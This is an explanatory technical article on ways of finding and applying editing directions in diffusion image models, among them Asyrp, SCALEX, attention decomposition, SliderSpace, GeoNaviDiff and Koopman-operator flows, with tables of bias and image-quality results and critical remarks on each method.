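The starting noise determines the picture, so it is a kind of code. Running the steps in reverse recovers noise that reproduces a given photograph well, so inversion is much less of a problem than in StyleGAN. But the noise has as many entries as the model's output, which is either the image or a compressed version of it, and no mapping network has arranged the noise so that moving in a straight line changes only one attribute. The network's internal activations are better organised, but each step has its own set, so an edit has to specify which steps to intervene at as well as what to change.

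In diffusion models, choosing which denoising steps to edit partly replaces choosing which layers to edit in StyleGAN. Early steps mostly determine an image's coarse features, and later steps mostly determine its fine detail.

### Editing the bottleneck

Many diffusion models use a U-Net, which shrinks its feature maps to a small grid and then enlarges them again. The activations in the middle are known as h-space. Kwon, Jeong and Uh showed in 2022 that shifting them can change attributes such as a smile. As Sun and colleagues explain, this method, Asyrp, uses the shifted activations for the picture estimate but the original ones for the remaining noise:

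$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\; P_t(h_t + \Delta h_t) + D_t(h_t)$$

Using the shift in both terms would almost cancel it. Suppose $\bar\alpha_t = 0.50$ and $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.51$, and the shift changes the predicted noise by $\Delta\epsilon$. The first term changes by $-0.714\,\Delta\epsilon$ and the second by $+0.700\,\Delta\epsilon$, which leaves only $-0.014\,\Delta\epsilon$. Using the shift in the first term alone keeps the full $-0.714\,\Delta\epsilon$.

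Asyrp applies the shift only in the earlier steps, then lets the model finish the picture normally. A separate small network computes the shift for each attribute. So h-space is a good place to make an edit, but it does not have a ready set of separate controls like StyleGAN2's style channels.

### Directions from prompts

*SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) avoids training by recording the h-space activations that a text prompt produces. In an ordinary diffusion model these activations vary too much between steps to be useful, so the researchers add a small set of weights that lets the model predict the finished picture in one step, and record h-space during that prediction. Adding the vector for "a portrait of a woman" and subtracting the one for "a portrait of a man" turned a king, a farmer and a scientist into women. This is the same arithmetic that Radford and colleagues used on faces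 in 2015, and the evidence is again example images.

Zeng and colleagues also measured whether a neutral prompt such as "a doctor" is closer in h-space to "a male doctor" or "a female doctor". They checked the result by generating images from the neutral prompt and classifying them with CLIP. The table covers five of their ten professions for two versions of Stable Diffusion. A larger number in the "lean" columns means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male prompt.

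| Profession | Male lean, version 1.5 | Images of women, version 1.5 | Male lean, XL | Images of women, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% | 0.0107 | 60% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 12% | 0.0185 | 3% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45% | 0.0371 | 23% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 2% | 0.0428 | 7% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 2% | 0.0917 | 0% |

The measure broadly predicts what the models draw, but not exactly. In both models, doctors lean further towards the male prompt than chefs do, yet more of the pictured doctors than of the pictured chefs are women. The results were similar when the researchers used "man" and "woman" instead of "male" and "female" (a correlation of 0.92), and less similar with "Mr" and "Ms" (0.72).

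Grouping the vectors for 24,700 captions of food gave clusters for soups and sandwiches, but also separate clusters for square and rectangular plates. Few people would have put plate shapes on a list of concepts to test. However, each vector comes from a caption, so the clusters may partly reflect how people worded the captions.

### Directions from attention weights

SeFa's idea of reading directions from a generator's weights has also carried over. Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing*, apply it to self-attention, the operation that lets each position in a feature map draw on all the others. It multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices, to give a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much each position draws on the others, and the values are what it receives. The method takes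 its directions from the eigenvectors of

$$C = W_Q^T W_Q + W_K^T W_K + W_V^T W_V$$

and adds a multiple of the chosen eigenvector to the features between 80% and 50% of the way from the clean picture back to pure noise.

The derivation is less secure than SeFa's, which is exact for a linear layer, so the method has to be judged by its results. Attention is not linear, so the researchers assume that the features have nearly equal, unrelated variation during these noisy steps. They also replace $S^T S$ with the identity matrix, where $S$ holds the attention weights. Because these weights are never negative and add up to one at each position, the replacement is exact only if every position attends to exactly one position.

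Those results are good. In a test of 15 directions on 100 faces each, edited faces had an average identity similarity of 0.82 to the originals, compared with 0.68 to 0.78 for four other methods, including Asyrp. A CLIP-based measure of whether the picture changed in the intended way gave 0.75, against 0.58 to 0.65. Weak edits could explain a high identity score, but not a higher score on the second measure. An edit took 3 seconds, compared with 79 for the fastest alternative. (The paper gives the saving as 60%, but these times imply 96%.)

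### Sliders and sparse features

Concept Sliders let a user control a diffusion model by varying the strength of small additions to its weights. SliderSpace, which Cherep and colleagues used to make faces for their experiments, finds a set of such sliders automatically. It generates many images, converts them to CLIP vectors and computes their principal components. It then trains one slider per component to shift an image's CLIP vector along that component. GANSpace is similar, but its components describe latent codes rather than finished images. For each subject, preparing the images took about three hours on one GPU, and training 64 sliders took another six.

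Components that are perpendicular in CLIP's space can still mix attributes. One of the ten face sliders that Cherep and colleagues kept is labeled "Masculine/Receding Hairline". They also searched for combinations of the ten sliders that would produce people matching each of ten descriptions. A vision-language model judged the search successful in all images for eight descriptions, in 20% for "Hispanic person" and in none for "elderly person", although the underlying model may well be able to draw both kinds of people. Age is a standard edit in StyleGAN, so a set of sliders can miss an obvious attribute. The test ran one search per description and left out 54 sliders, so its results reflect this selection more than SliderSpace in general.

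Sparse autoencoders can also provide a list of separate controls. In a comparison of h-space methods, Zeng and colleagues describe a method by Shi and colleagues that aims to reduce bias. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck and uses gradients to pick which features to change. The resulting directions work across images, but unlike SCALEX, the method needs training.

### Carrying style channels into h-space

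GeoNaviDiff borrows its controls from StyleGAN2 and uses the diffusion model only to make the picture. Sun and colleagues train it as follows:

1. The e4e encoder inverts a photograph, and StyleGAN2 makes two images from the code: a plain reconstruction and a version with one style channel changed.
2. The program adds the same noise to the photograph and both generated images, records the h-space activations for each, and rescales them to length one. The three results are points on a sphere.
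3. The arc from the reconstruction to the edited version represents the edit. The program moves this arc along the sphere so that it starts at the photograph's own point.
4. A network learns to predict the moved arc from the channel change, the step and the photograph's activations.

Measuring the edit from e4e's reconstruction, rather than from the original photograph, keeps e4e's errors out of the measurement. Otherwise, those errors would count as part of the edit even if the style channel had not changed.

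Moving along the sphere also preserves the length of the activations, whereas adding a shift does not. If $h$ has length 10 and we add a shift of length 5 at right angles to it, the sum has length $\sqrt{125} \approx 11.2$. In a U-Net, this length normally varies with the strength of the signals that bypass the bottleneck, and a mismatch between the two causes visible artifacts.

One network handles all the channels, whereas Asyrp needs a separate network for each attribute. The table gives the FID (lower is better) for three kinds of subject.

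| Method | Human faces | Animal faces | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with e4e | 75.7 | 26.7 | 84.1 |
| Asyrp | 53.9 | 20.9 | 28.5 |
| GeoNaviDiff | 26.8 | 13.7 | 18.9 |

GeoNaviDiff also had the highest DCI disentanglement score on human faces, at 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the next best method. Its edits were the smoothest and caused the least change outside the target area. But none of the reported metrics measures how much each method changed the intended attribute, and a method that barely altered the photograph would do well on FID, smoothness and unwanted change. The approach also needs a StyleGAN2 for each kind of subject and can learn only the changes that generator can make.

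### Building a single code

Turan, Siozopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators*, try to supply the missing code. They work with flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network gives the velocity that carries noise towards a picture. They train an encoder that maps each stage of this process into a space of about 1,000 dimensions, where the motion follows one fixed matrix $L$:

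$$z_1 = e^{L} z_0$$

A single multiplication then converts the noise's code into the picture's code. Subtracting one average code from another gives a direction for an attribute such as sunglasses, and a further search finds the corresponding change to the original model's noise.

The researchers also tested the modes of $L$, which are directions defined by $L$ itself. For each attribute, they looked for the mode that most consistently moved images towards or away from it, as measured by CLIP. On a scale where 1 means every image moved the same way, the best mode scored 0.97 for glasses, 0.94 for brown hair, 0.52 for smiles and 0.45 for youth. The best of many modes will score well above zero by luck, so it is more informative to compare these scores with a control. A version trained to match only the start and end of the process scored 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.32 respectively. Glasses and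 brown hair clearly have modes of their own, but smiles scored about the same as in the control. The face images were only 32 × 32 pixels, and the researchers expect the matrix to become unwieldy at high resolution unless the method works on compressed images.

### What depends on the architecture

Of the GAN editing methods, the ways of finding directions have carried over best to diffusion models. Averages, principal components and eigenvectors all have working counterparts there, though a person or CLIP still has to name the directions. Diffusion models lack the places where GAN methods apply a direction. They have no W in which one step edits the whole picture, and the closest substitute for single style channels, GeoNaviDiff, has to take them from a GAN.

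The substitutes also depend on architecture. Asyrp, SCALEX and GeoNaviDiff all need the bottleneck of a U-Net, and many newer diffusion models are transformers without this bottleneck. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the search for a similar space in transformers to future work. Anand and colleagues have not yet extended their method to diffusion transformers either. SliderSpace already works on FLUX, a diffusion transformer, because it needs only adjustable weights and finished images that CLIP can compare.
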